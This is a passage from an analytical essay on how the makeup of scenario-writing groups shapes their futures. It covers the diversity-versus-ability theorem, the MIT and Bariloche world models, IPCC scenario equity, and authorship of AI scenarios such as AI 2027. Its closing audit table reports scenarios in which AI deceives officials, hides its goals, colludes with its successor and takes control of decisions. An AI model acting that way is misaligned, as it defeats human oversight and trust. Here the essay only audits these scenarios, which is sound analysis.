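Solver 1 has the best individual average, but a group made up only of copies of solver 1 will stop at b if it starts from draft a. If solver 2 joins, it can move the group from b to c, and solver 1 can then move it from c to d. Together they reach the best draft from every starting point. Solvers 2 and 3 as a pair average 0.81, which also beats solver 1 alone. Solver 3 has the same average as solver 2, but adding it to solver 1 doesn't help, because the only improvement it can make is one that solver 1 already makes.

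In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argues that the theorem is false as published because it needs a further assumption that no two solutions have the same value. She says the corrected theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. Those assumptions guarantee that the whole pool working together will always find the best solution and that any solver working alone will sometimes fail.

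Thompson also objects that the theorem relies on unlimited identical copies of each solver. In her example, the pool has six solvers. Rolling a die 50 times to choose a random team will almost certainly select all six. Rolling it 10,000 times and taking the best 50 from the results will almost certainly produce 50 copies of the best solver. The theorem therefore compares a team that has every available skill with a team that has only one solver's skills, which is not a choice employers face with real applicants.

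Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation in which ten solvers chosen at random beat the ten best out of 6,840. Thompson reproduced this result, but when she chose teams whose members were as different from each other as possible by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than the median random team. She concludes that the benefit came from randomness, not diversity.

Others have defended the theorem. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* calls Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but considers her point about randomness valuable. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* argues that diversity explains the simulation's result, and that researchers need to be clearer about how they define and measure diversity.

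Whichever side is right, later work on the models gives reasons for caution. Grim, Singer and colleagues, in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, found that the advantage of diverse groups depended on how random the problem was. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated the simulations and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models don't provide reliable evidence of whether and when it does. Romaniega replaces several premises with ones he considers more realistic, including a ban on copies, and derives a theorem in which ability beats diversity. He still regards diversity as one important factor among others.

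The theorem still supports Mayo-Wilson's modest point that choosing the best individuals is not necessarily the right way to form a team. A ministry therefore can't assume that the ten people with the best forecasting records would make the best scenario group of ten. It also can't cite the theorem as evidence that a mixed group would do better, because scenario groups don't meet the theorem's premises.

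Members of a scenario group often disagree about what counts as a harm, so they have no shared scale for ranking sets of scenarios. This needn't be a disadvantage. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* uses a different model, in which scientists with differing standards can, under certain conditions, reach more satisfying results than scientists who share the same ones. Real groups also don't adopt every improvement that a member offers, as the hidden-profile experiments showed. And the theorem assumes that somebody can always improve on the current solution, which rules out any blind spot shared by the whole pool, so it can't show that a broad group has none.

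## What happened when another group took up the same question?

Most of the panels that foresight researchers have compared only filled in questionnaires. In a few larger cases, a second group objected to an influential set of futures and either built its own or checked the first set for bias. In the 1970s, researchers in Argentina responded to a world model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) by building their own. More recently, researchers in India examined the scenarios used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body.

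### Two models of the world

The Club of Rome, an informal association of industrialists, scientists and officials, invited a team at MIT to study the limits to economic and population growth. The Volkswagen Foundation paid for the work. In *The Limits to Growth* (1972), Meadows, Meadows and colleagues describe a computer model in which feedback loops connect population, industrial capital, food, nonrenewable resources and pollution. For example, industry produces the means to build more industry, but it also uses up resources and pollutes.

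The "standard run" assumed no major change in human values or in how the world economy worked. Industry grew until resources became so costly to extract that investment couldn't keep up with wear and tear. Industry then collapsed, farming and health services declined with it, and population fell as food and medical care ran short. When the team doubled the supply of resources, growth lasted a little longer and pollution caused the collapse instead. To prevent collapse, the team proposed holding population and industrial capital constant.

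The Club of Rome discussed the findings at meetings in Moscow and Rio de Janeiro in 1971. Its executive committee wrote in a commentary on the book that there had been "no substantial disagreement" with the book's perspectives. But the Latin Americans at a Rio meeting, evidently the same one, decided that the Bariloche Foundation in Argentina should build a different model. *Catastrophe or New Society?* (Herrera, Scolnik and colleagues, 1976) summarizes the result. A Canadian government agency, the International Development Research Centre, funded the project, and the Club supported the feasibility study.

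Herrera and colleagues argued that the predicted catastrophe was "already a reality for the majority of mankind", in the form of hunger, illiteracy, bad housing and early death. They estimated that nearly two-thirds of humanity lived in poverty. If they were right, a story that sets the disaster in the next century leaves out most of the people already living through one. They blamed these conditions on the unequal distribution of power between and within nations, rather than on physical limits. They also thought it absurd to ask people living near subsistence to worry about the distant future, and expected environmental protection to fail worldwide until everyone had an acceptable standard of living.

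The Bariloche team therefore changed the question from what would happen as growth approached the planet's limits, which the MIT team had asked, to whether every region could meet its people's basic needs, mainly from its own resources, if it began turning into an egalitarian society in 1980. Their scenario was openly normative, and they called the society they wanted "essentially socialist".

Their model divided the world into the developed countries, Latin America, Africa and Asia. Each region's economy had five sectors: food, housing, education, capital goods and everything else. The output of each sector depended on how much capital and labour it received:

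output = capital^a × wages^(1 − a)

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much capital matters relative to labour. If a is 0.5, a sector with the same capital and four times the labour doubles its output. The team chose this formula because it lets poor regions make up for a shortage of machinery with labour. For each year, the computer divided capital and labour among the sectors to maximise life expectancy at birth, whereas most such models maximised an economic measure such as national income. In the model, better living conditions lowered the birth rate, which made it easier to meet everyone's needs in later years.

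In the main run, Latin America met all its basic needs by 1992 and Africa by 2008. If the existing distribution of income had continued, Latin America would have needed about 50 more years and Africa 38. Asia failed to meet its basic needs. It ran out of new farmland by 2010, and after 2040 its food supply fell below what people need to survive. When the team assumed crop yields of six tonnes per hectare instead of four, Asia met its needs by 2020 but ran short of food again some time after 2060.

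| | MIT | Bariloche |
|---|---|---|
| Team | 17 people, ten of them from the US | 19 people, recruited for an Argentine foundation |
| Specialisms found in only one team | Socio-political trends | Health, housing, education |
| Question | What happens as growth nears physical limits? | Can every region meet its people's basic needs? |
| People in the model | One average world population | Four regional populations, with equal access to basic goods |
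| Catastrophe | A future collapse of industry and population | Poverty that already exists |
| Main policy | Stop the growth of population and capital | Share basic goods equally and slow growth in rich countries |

The two teams' aims were closer than they appear in the table. Meadows and colleagues also wanted a world that met each person's basic material needs. The Club's committee warned that a proposal by rich nations to freeze the economic development of poor ones would look like "a final act of neocolonialism".

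But the MIT model couldn't show who went hungry. An average food supply can be adequate while some people overeat and others starve. Meadows and colleagues said they had left out national boundaries and did not calculate inequalities, so the omission was deliberate, but it limited what they could conclude. They called population growth the greatest possible obstacle to a more equal distribution of resources, a claim their model could not test. The Bariloche team concluded almost the opposite, that the only adequate way to control population growth was to improve living conditions.

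### Where each model was weak

About forty people, most of them Club members, commented on a draft of the MIT book. Some thought the model lumped too much together, or that it underestimated new technology and undiscovered minerals. Others called it "technocratic" because it left out social factors such as changing values. The Club's committee accepted this last criticism. It replied that new technology and mineral discoveries would probably only delay the crisis.

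Herrera and colleagues objected more fundamentally to treating mineral reserves as a fixed stock. Companies explore only when there is a market for what they find, and a deposit counts as a reserve only if they can mine it profitably with current technology. By the 1970s the world had used more of most minerals than the total reserves known in 1900, yet known reserves of nearly all the important ones had grown. This objection undermines the standard run, but not the run with doubled resources, in which pollution caused the collapse. On pollution, the team argued that countries could afford to control it, citing an estimate that doing so would cost the US at most 2% of its national income in 2000.

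The Bariloche team set out to correct the MIT group's omissions, but its own model was weakest where the MIT model was most detailed. It had no explicit variables for natural resources or pollution, and the team assumed that the cost of raw materials and energy would stay roughly constant from 1960 to 2060. Because the model couldn't produce the kind of collapse that the MIT team had warned about, its success in most regions is not evidence against one. The report's discussion of pollution covers waste heat and a hypothesis that the atmosphere was cooling, but doesn't mention warming caused by carbon dioxide.

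The Asian run exposed another fault in the model, which still gave a life expectancy of almost 67 years in 2040, when the food supply was falling towards starvation levels. Housing and schooling kept the figure high, and the formula had no minimum for food. The team reported this and stopped the run there, but the computer was also maximising life expectancy.

The team also assumed that every country would adopt the same policies from 1980, and did not study how that might happen. Landowners and wealthy minorities, who would have lost most from the plan, had no way to resist it in the model.

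Meadows and colleagues said they had left wars and epidemics out of their model, and the Bariloche model had no variable for either. A second group can fill a gap left by the first, but both groups may also leave out the same things.

### Who builds climate scenarios

The IPCC's reports on cutting emissions rely on integrated assessment models, which link the economy, energy use, land use and the climate. A modeller typically sets a limit on warming, which translates into a budget for total emissions, and the model calculates the cheapest way to stay within it. Many of the models apply a single carbon price to the whole world, so emissions fall first wherever cuts cost least.

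Research groups submit their scenarios to the IPCC, whose authors decide which to use. For the Sixth Assessment Report, they based their analysis on 1,202 of the 2,425 submitted. Third World Network's *Equity assessment of global mitigation pathways in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (2023) objects that the chosen scenarios don't represent the literature, because the IPCC's authors set the criteria. Setting the criteria makes those authors part of the scenario group, but it doesn't establish that their choices were biased. Testing for bias would require comparing the rejected scenarios with the accepted ones.

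*Advancing representations of equity and justice in climate mitigation futures* (Pachauri, Brutschin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the modelling groups are mostly in Europe, North America and Japan, and that few social scientists, Indigenous people or researchers from other regions take part. The essay reviews earlier studies but doesn't count modellers by country or discipline, so it can't show how large the imbalance is.

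Of the essay's 23 authors, 14 are affiliated with the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, which hosted a meeting on the Bariloche model in 1974. Six have posts in Africa, Latin America or Asia outside Japan. Pachauri and colleagues acknowledge that working mostly at well-resourced institutions in richer countries shapes their own blind spots. National projects can be narrow too. *Involving stakeholders in scenario-building* (2023) describes a Norwegian climate project whose workshop included no trade unions or campaign groups.

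### Who gets the income and energy in 2050?

In *Equity assessment of global mitigation pathways in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report*, Kanitkar, Mythri and Jayaraman (2024) analysed 556 scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C or 2°C and divide the world into ten regions. In all of them, today's global inequalities in income, energy use and emissions continue in 2050. Developed countries in the scenarios also burn more fossil fuel per person in 2050 than developing countries, and remove less carbon dioxide from the air. Jayaraman and Kanitkar's poster for the UN climate talks, *No Equity in the IPCC AR6 Global Modelled Scenarios*, calls equity "completely absent" from the scenarios.

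Part of the dispute comes from mixing two kinds of scenario. These pathways are normative about temperature but closer to predictive about income, because the modellers take economic growth from storylines written beforehand. Pachauri and colleagues point out that in the most widely used storyline, "middle of the road", income inequality falls about twice as fast as it has in recent years. That may be too hopeful as a forecast, but the pathways still don't show what a fair route to 1.5°C would look like.

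Modellers reply that where emissions fall is a separate question from who pays. *Fairness considerations in global mitigation investments* describes the IPCC pathways as leaving open who should finance them, and then works out each region's fair share. For instance, a solar farm may be cheapest to build in India even if it is fairest for Germany to pay for it. Modellers also defend the uniform carbon price as a diagnostic tool that readers sometimes mistake for a policy proposal.

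Pachauri and colleagues concede much of the case against these replies. The payments would run from a few hundred billion dollars to trillions and are politically contested. Sharing out costs afterwards can't repair a pathway designed without regard to fairness. Paying for the solar farm also wouldn't change another of Kanitkar and colleagues' findings, that an Indian household in the scenario would use less energy than a German one.

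According to Pachauri and colleagues, the models tend to default to the lowest cost when the storyline doesn't specify how countries should share the effort, but they can include such conditions if the storyline does. The EU's scientific advisory board on climate change got a different answer without building a new model. It judged existing scenarios by fairness as well as feasibility, and recommended that the EU cut its net emissions by 90–95% from 1990 levels by 2040. This was stricter than the median scenario because of the EU's large past emissions.

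Attention to fairness has also changed with the treaties. Modellers explored effort-sharing more fully under the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets for developed countries. Pachauri and colleagues suggest that modellers explored it less before the Sixth Assessment because the Paris Agreement lets each country set its own target. If so, effort-sharing faded from the scenarios because the policy question changed, regardless of who did the modelling.

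Some newer scenarios are broader. The Sixth Assessment's illustrative pathways included one with low energy demand and another built around sustainable development. Since then, researchers have been developing scenarios in which poor countries' incomes catch up faster, or in which everyone has enough energy for a decent life. Modellers are also collecting national scenarios in a shared database. But in February 2026 Pachauri and colleagues still described the involvement of outside groups in global modelling as fragmented and limited. They also warn that guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of energy may not be enough, because a model that minimises cost could still assign most of the emissions cuts to regions just above that level while rich regions go on consuming as before.

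### Was it the people or the purpose?

The MIT and Bariloche teams produced different futures. The climate case is weaker evidence, because Kanitkar and colleagues analysed other people's scenarios instead of writing their own. They found a pattern that matters to developing countries, but their analysis doesn't show what futures they would have modelled themselves.

Even in the 1970s case, the effect of the group's makeup is hard to separate from the effects of purpose, funding and politics. According to Herrera and colleagues, a six-member committee and some specialists had settled on equality, basic needs and a division into regions during planning, before Herrera chose a team to carry out the plan. The experts on health and housing were probably included because the question required them, so their presence does little to explain why those needs were on the agenda. The committee's makeup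 may have mattered more, since the project began with Latin Americans who were dissatisfied with the MIT model.

The MIT team was also less uniform than its reputation might suggest. Meadows and colleagues list Donella Meadows from the US, Farhad Hakimzadeh from Iran and Nirmala Murthy from India as having worked on population. The model still had one average population. The team had started from a prototype by MIT professor Jay Forrester and deliberately kept its own version simple. Like latecomers to the hospital workshop, members from poorer countries may have little influence on a model whose structure is already fixed.

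These cases are also a biased sample, because people remember them for the disagreement between groups. A second team that reached much the same answer to the MIT question would probably have attracted far less attention, so famous disputes can't show how often a change of group changes the result. A fair test would give different groups the same brief, budget and modelling method. The groups in these cases didn't share those conditions, and groups writing AI scenarios don't either.

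## Who writes the best-known AI scenarios?

The groups behind the best-known AI scenarios differ in their members, funders, readers and questions. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues aimed for predictive accuracy in *AI 2027* (2025) and recommended a plan in *AI 2040*. The UK Government Office for Science produced *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), and Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues wrote *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The other three are CFG's five stories, the World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026), and an essay about an economic crisis from the financial research firm Citrini. The essay's preface appears in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*.

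| Scenario or set | Writers and base | Funding | Outside input | Question | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 (April 2025) | Five authors, US nonprofit | Survival and Flourishing Fund, an unnamed donor, smaller grants | Over 100 reviewers, 79 of them named; about 25 tabletop exercises | What will the arrival of superhuman AI look like? | Predictive |
| AI 2040: Plan A (July 2026) | Six named authors, same nonprofit | Same | Total not found; at least two outside reviewers | How should the US handle superintelligence? | Normative |
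| GO-Science (June 2026) | Nine officials, UK | UK government | 13 government bodies in workshops; 16 named external experts | What might policies have to withstand by 2030? | Exploratory |
| OECD (February 2026) | Six staff, international organisation based in France | No outside funder acknowledged | Nine interviewed experts, nine national delegations, an expert group | How capable could AI be by 2030? | Exploratory |
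| CFG (2025) | Think tank staff, Europe | Not stated in its account of the method | 20 experts, 18 of them named | Which AI futures should policymakers prepare for? | Exploratory |
| Citrini (February 2026) | Two investors, US | Not found | None mentioned in the preface | Could AI succeed and still damage the economy? | Exploratory |
| World Economic Forum (2026) | Forum staff, Switzerland | Not found | Corporate strategy officers and other experts; number not found | How could AI and talent trends change jobs by 2030? | Exploratory |

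All seven come from North America or Europe. The table covers scenarios widely read by English speakers, so it may leave out sets written in Africa, Asia or Latin America.

### AI 2027 and AI 2040

Four people wrote the content of *AI 2027*, and the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes their careers. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI. Eli Lifland led a RAND forecasting programme's all-time rankings. Thomas Larsen had founded an AI safety advocacy group and done research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations. Romeo Dean was finishing a master's degree in computer science at Harvard and specialised in AI chips. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote their text in a livelier style. None of the four biographies mentions work on employment, health or welfare.

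The team wrote the story up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on to the end, before scrapping the draft and starting again. It later added a more hopeful ending. The scenario's main page mentions feedback from over 100 people, while the About page refers to hundreds of reviewers. Neither page identifies which suggestions the team accepted. The 79 reviewers who agreed to be named include people outside the team's specialisms, such as the economist Anton Korinek, and at least one prominent critic of claims about language models, Gary Marcus.

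They also drew on tabletop exercises, in which 8 to 14 people spend four hours playing out the development of advanced AI. Past players include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. Each game begins in the scenario's April 2027, after a US company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. AI Futures Project chose that date because it considers later events much harder to predict. Players have to accept this opening, but they can change what happens next, and their games have ended in very different ways.

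The *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, on a forum for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, lists six authors for the sequel. Four of them wrote *AI 2027*. Of the other two, Brendan Halstead is on the project's staff and Ryan Greenblatt had reviewed *AI 2027*. An author list can leave out someone who helped to shape a scenario. Alexander, for example, wrote some of the sequel's text but is not listed. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he explains that he contributed less this time and wanted more freedom to discuss the plan.

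The intended readers shaped it too. According to Alexander's post, the team moved its ideas about dividing up galaxies out of the main text because it feared they would put off Washington policymakers. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who had reviewed *AI 2027*, reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts, objected to framing the story as a race with China and recommended removing the dates. The published version has both the race framing and the dates. The team may not have been open to changing the frame, or it may have considered the objection and had good reasons to reject it. Mowshowitz defends the team, arguing that people in Washington already think in terms of a race.

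*Additional research for Plan A* describes US domestic governance as further outside the team's expertise and invites others to improve on its proposals. A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's announcement may have found an example of this weakness. He argued that the story assumes political leaders will adopt the AI safety community's view of the world, and that it never considers the US government taking over the AI companies. The team knew it was weak on politics, but it may still have overlooked this particular possibility.

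### Officials, experts and think tank staff

The UK scenarios update a set that the Government Office for Science created in 2023. Officials built the first set using workshops and morphological analysis, a method that lists every combination of outcomes and removes those that don't make sense. Five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each gave 32 combinations. The team cut these to 13, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The office's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* says it consulted over 70 experts, but acknowledges that it may have missed some evidence or perspectives in the rush to prepare for a November 2023 summit.

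For the 2026 update, officials rewrote the evidence but kept most of the framework. Peer reviewers changed the scenarios' structure as well as their details by getting officials to treat job losses as a separate uncertainty instead of part of AI adoption.

Departments responsible for health, education, transport, defence and justice joined the workshops, so the group had a wider range of practical knowledge than a team of AI specialists would have. Of the 16 external experts, eight are at universities, five at think tanks, research institutes or nonprofits, and three at companies. None represents a trade union, a patients' association or a consumer group. Officials may know a lot about the people their departments serve, but they know them mostly as administrators.

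Much like the imaginary ministry in the earlier example, the health department has since adapted three of the scenarios to health and social care. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others about whether the results were credible and complete. The department examined patients' experience, among other things, but GO-Science's list of the kinds of people interviewed doesn't mention patients.

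The OECD paper has a narrower focus on AI capabilities, so Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine people chosen for their knowledge of computer science or robotics. Five work in Europe, two in North America, one in Chile and one in Japan. The eight interview questions covered what AI systems will be able to do, how much human involvement they will need and what evidence supports these expectations. None covered who might be harmed. This omission becomes a problem only if a government uses the paper as a complete set of scenarios for planning.

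Delegations from nine countries also contributed, including Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. Judging by the countries listed, the OECD's group is the most international of the seven, although the acknowledgements don't show what each delegation added.

CFG gives the fullest account of its method. Staff began with 25 parameters that could affect major decisions about AI and kept nine, each with a yes-or-no answer, which allowed 512 combinations. They discarded the combinations they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories, which they later reworked. They set aside job loss as a parameter because, in their view, it depends largely on how autonomous AI becomes. Such a parameter can still appear in a story, but it no longer determines which stories the staff write.

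The outside experts commented on drafts, so most of these choices came before their formal feedback. CFG asked them about gaps in the analysis and whether it had represented the key actors well. It had assumed that an arms race between the US and China would lead to open conflict, but their feedback led it to add a second ending in which the rivalry settles into a long standoff.

CFG invited nobody with direct ties to industry, in order to stay independent of commercial interests. It concedes that some perspectives may still be under-represented, and says it prioritised technical and governance expertise. The process ran over several months, and some experts dropped out or couldn't find the time. A consultation that long probably favours people whose jobs already involve thinking about AI.

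### Investors and strategists

Citrini's group had a different background and a much simpler method. According to the preface quoted by OODA Loop, Alap Shah asked whether optimism about AI could prove right and still be bad for the economy, and he and Citrini brainstormed the answer. *Meet Alap Shah* (Das, 2026) describes Shah as a technology entrepreneur and investor. His co-author, James van Geelen, runs Citrini. Their essay is written as an investors' memo from June 2028, and they call it a scenario rather than a prediction.

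People in finance disagree about whether AI threatens markets. Fortune (2026) reports that Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a detailed rebuttal to Citrini. One of Citrini's two authors had been an analyst at Citadel, a hedge fund with the same founder, according to eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*. Both Citrini and Citadel Securities treated the economy as the main subject.

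The World Economic Forum drew on its community of chief strategy officers, along with experts from its industry and foresight networks, for its paper on what AI and the supply of talent could mean for corporate strategy and investment. A group of job seekers given the same title would probably have focused on something else.

In each of these cases the question fits the writers' line of work, but that doesn't prove that their backgrounds led to it. The World Economic Forum may have chosen the question first and then invited people who could answer it, just as the planners of the Bariloche model settled on basic needs before recruiting experts in health and housing.

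### The same names and the same sources

Planners have reason to be cautious about treating agreement among these sets as independent confirmation, because the acknowledgements show that some people contributed to more than one. Of the 18 experts that CFG names, six also wrote or reviewed *AI 2027*, the UK set or the OECD paper. They include Kokotajlo, Lifland, and the OECD paper's first two authors, Hamish Hobbs and Dexter Docherty. Hobbs also advised GO-Science, as did Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another of CFG's experts. Korinek advised GO-Science and reviewed *AI 2027*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reviewed *AI 2027* and was one of the OECD's nine interviewees.

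No single group writes all the scenarios, and most people appear on only one list, but some of the groups are connected in ways the lists don't show. CFG used *AI 2027*'s estimates of computing power as a benchmark for its own estimates, and its staff met regularly with other scenario writers in an informal study group. Hobbs and colleagues benefited from discussions with the people who wrote the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on AI risks. The Hobbs scenarios then contributed to that report's 2026 edition, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. GO-Science cites the 2026 edition.

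The fastest OECD and GO-Science scenarios also describe robots in the same words, as able to cope with "complex tasks in dynamic real-world environments" across many kinds of work. The OECD paper came out four months earlier. Reusing a good description is sensible and makes the two sets easier to compare, but if the OECD's experts overlooked something about robots, the UK set may repeat the omission. In the earlier model of who finds what, these groups would count as partly dependent rather than separate.

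### Research on the AI safety community

Many of the people on these lists belong to what *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) calls an epistemic community, roughly a network whose members share ways of producing and judging knowledge. The paper argues that this community grew out of overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and threats to human survival, with the support of large sums of money. It examines four of the community's activities: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. In its account, recruitment and knowledge production reinforce each other, and members carry the community's ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations.

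*AI 2027* is linked to all four activities. AI Futures Project directs newcomers to courses and fellowships, cites its authors' forecasting records, employs former safety researchers and offers cash for alternative scenarios. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, built the scenario's website.

One reply is that much of this would be true of any young field. Its researchers usually share funders, meet at the same events and train their own successors, and they can still be right. The OECD interviews also suggest that belief in very rapid progress extends beyond one network. Some of the nine experts thought AI could match or surpass people by 2030, while others doubted it would do so even over decades. But the sample is small, and two of the nine, Bengio and Stuart Russell, were already well known for warning about AI's dangers.

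Cremer and Kemp (2021) make a more political criticism in *Democratising Risk*, a paper about the study of human extinction and civilisational collapse. They argue that the field is dominated by a "techno-utopian" outlook, which combines hopes for radically enhanced humans, a moral theory that adds up everyone's wellbeing, and a strong concern for the distant future. Few people hold this combination of views, yet the risks affect everyone, so Cremer and Kemp consider it undemocratic to let such a small group define those risks. They call for more varied methods and funding and for more public participation. They also wrote that they lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over whether to publish the paper. If their experience is typical, a reviewer who depends on the same funders may keep some criticisms private.

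Part of the answer to them is that people don't need unusual values to fear a catastrophe. Scott Alexander argued in a 2022 essay, *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, that a disaster which could kill people alive today matters whether or not one cares about distant generations. This is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it doesn't settle who should decide what else belongs in the scenarios, or what counts as a good outcome. A narrow set of values has the most influence on those questions.

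Evidence on demographics is thinner. In a 2022 survey of effective altruists by the research group Rethink Priorities, about two-thirds of respondents were men and about three-quarters were white. Respondents chose whether to take part, and many effective altruists work on global poverty or animal welfare instead of AI, so the figures are only a rough guide to the AI safety community and even rougher for scenario writers. The lists of contributors to the scenarios give names and often employers, but not age, ethnicity or social background. Such data also wouldn't reveal much about deep-level diversity. For example, Ngo and the *AI 2040* team disagreed about basic features of the plan, despite moving in the same circles.

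Former colleagues who fall out can likewise share assumptions. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* argues that Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI over safety shows he disagreed with the company in at least one serious way, but speculates that he probably kept most of its ideas about which safety concerns are legitimate.

### How people join

Several ordinary steps in the published methods make it more likely that a participant already believes in extreme AI risk, although none of the methods requires that belief.

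For people who want to get involved, AI Futures Project recommends a course on AI governance, two policy fellowships and MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. Halstead went through MATS, and both he and Dean held fellowships at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Other staff that AI Futures Project lists came from organisations that run AI safety fellowships or manage effective altruist funds. People who think the danger is exaggerated have little reason to apply for such programmes, so few of them make the contacts that lead to an invitation to review a draft.

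Some of these people also have ties through funding. Tom Davidson, one of CFG's experts, used to work for Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research. Jonas Vollmer, who helped to run the exercises for *AI 2027*, also helped to manage an AI venture fund and philanthropic foundation. In his post on Plan A, Alexander mentions having recommended grants to organisations developing the monitoring technology on which the plan relies. Researchers who hope for such grants have a reason to be tactful about the plan, though he may well have recommended the grants because he believed in it.

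Sceptics also exclude themselves. The journalist Timothy Lee, whom Mowshowitz quotes, found *AI 2040* so implausible that he didn't know where to begin. Lee described an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and people who don't, with each side baffled by the other. Mowshowitz thinks Lee is wrong, but accepts that someone who rejects the premise may reasonably decline to discuss the details. If most sceptics do decline, most of the remaining reviewers will accept the premise, even if everyone is invited.

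One exception is Andy Masley, an early reviewer of *AI 2040*, who describes himself as extremely agnostic about how hard it is to make AI safe and how AI will affect the economy. He took the plan's assumptions as given and was surprised at how hard it was to find holes in its conclusions. His review is therefore a useful check on the plan's reasoning, but not on its assumptions.

AI Futures Project has also tried to attract critics by offering $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. Anyone can enter, but the authors decide what counts as high quality. One of the three past scenarios they give as examples is *AI and Leviathan* by Samuel Hammond, one of the 79 named reviewers.

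## Which harms and which people do AI scenarios include and leave out?

To show that a scenario leaves something out, a critic needs a list of what it could have included. The fullest is probably the AI Risk Repository, a public database based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) describe in *The AI Risk Repository* how they searched academic and preprint databases for documents that classify the risks of AI and found about 17,000 records. They screened nearly 8,000 of these, using machine learning to judge when further screening was unlikely to find anything relevant. After adding later suggestions from experts, they had 74 documents and 1,725 risks.

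The team sorted the risks by starting with an existing classification and changing its categories until the risks fitted. The current version has seven broad domains, such as misinformation and misuse by malicious actors, divided into 24 subdomains. Most lists of AI risks are much narrower. The average document covered 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covered 20. Only 7% of the documents included risks from interactions between AI systems, and 3% included the welfare of AI systems.

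The repository has gaps too. The team excluded non-English documents and those about a single place or industry, so a study of AI lending in Kenya wouldn't have qualified. The list also changes over time. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm, has a version with 23 subdomains. The repository doesn't record who suffers from each risk, or how likely or severe it is, so anyone checking which affected populations a scenario covers needs a second list.

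### An audit of two scenarios

The audit below is the author's own, and no second coder checked it. It compares two of the seven scenario sets: *AI 2027*, which a small nonprofit wrote as a prediction, and the UK set, which government officials wrote to explore a range of futures. The section later applies the same questions to three pieces of writing about Africa and the Global South.

The audit covers the text and footnotes of *AI 2027* up to December 2027 in the "race" ending, plus the AI Futures Project's short summary of how that ending finishes. It also covers the UK set's executive summary, the summaries of all five scenarios and the full narrative of one of them, "Slow Burn", in which AI progress slows. Harms missing from these passages could still appear elsewhere, especially in the other four UK narratives, so the UK set may include more harms than the audit found.

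- **Central:** the harm changes the course of a story, or is among the outcomes in a scenario's summary.
- **Mentioned:** the text refers to the harm, but the story would run much the same without it.
- **Absent:** the passages don't refer to it.

Doubtful cases get the higher code, so the absences are harder to dispute. The subdomains follow the definitions in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, with shortened names.

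| Harm | *AI 2027* | UK scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | Absent | Absent |
| Toxic content | Mentioned: chatbots' past abuse of users | Absent |
| Worse performance for some groups | Absent | Absent |
| Loss of privacy | Mentioned: an AI can pass on officials' secrets | Absent |
| Attacks on AI systems | Central: China steals a model | Mentioned: attackers hijack agents |
| False information | Mentioned: invented citations and data | Mentioned: false accounts of major events |
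| Loss of shared reality | Mentioned: an AI agrees with each user's politics | Mentioned: synthetic media erode trust |
| Propaganda and surveillance | Mentioned: propaganda bots | Mentioned: hostile states' agents work on voters |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | Central: a bioweapon kills everyone | Central: attackers outpace defenders |
| Fraud and targeted manipulation | Mentioned: scams that an AI should refuse to assist | Absent |
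| Overreliance | Central: officials trust a deceptive AI | Mentioned: young people depend on AI companions |
| Loss of human agency | Central: AI gains control over decisions | Central: people drop out of most tasks |
| Concentrated power and wealth | Central: one company grows too powerful | Central: profits go overseas |
| Job loss and inequality | Central: job fears help to bring in oversight | Central: many office workers lose their jobs |
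| Devaluation of human effort | Mentioned: researchers' last useful months | Mentioned: displaced workers accept lower pay |
| Competitive racing | Central: the US races China | Central: a race pushes safety aside |
| Governance failure | Central: a committee keeps a dangerous AI running | Central: nobody can easily confirm compliance |
| Environmental harm | Absent | Absent |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Central: an AI designs its successor to serve it | Central: AI systems hide their goals |
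| Dangerous capabilities | Central: superhuman hacking and persuasion | Central: AI could cause severe harm |
| Unreliable systems | Mentioned: agents bungle tasks | Mentioned: agents delete emails |
| Systems nobody can explain | Central: researchers can't read an AI's thoughts | Mentioned: safety becomes harder to evaluate |
| AI welfare | Mentioned: AIs claim to be sentient | Absent |
| Several AIs interacting | Central: an AI colludes with its successor | Central: AI systems coordinate |

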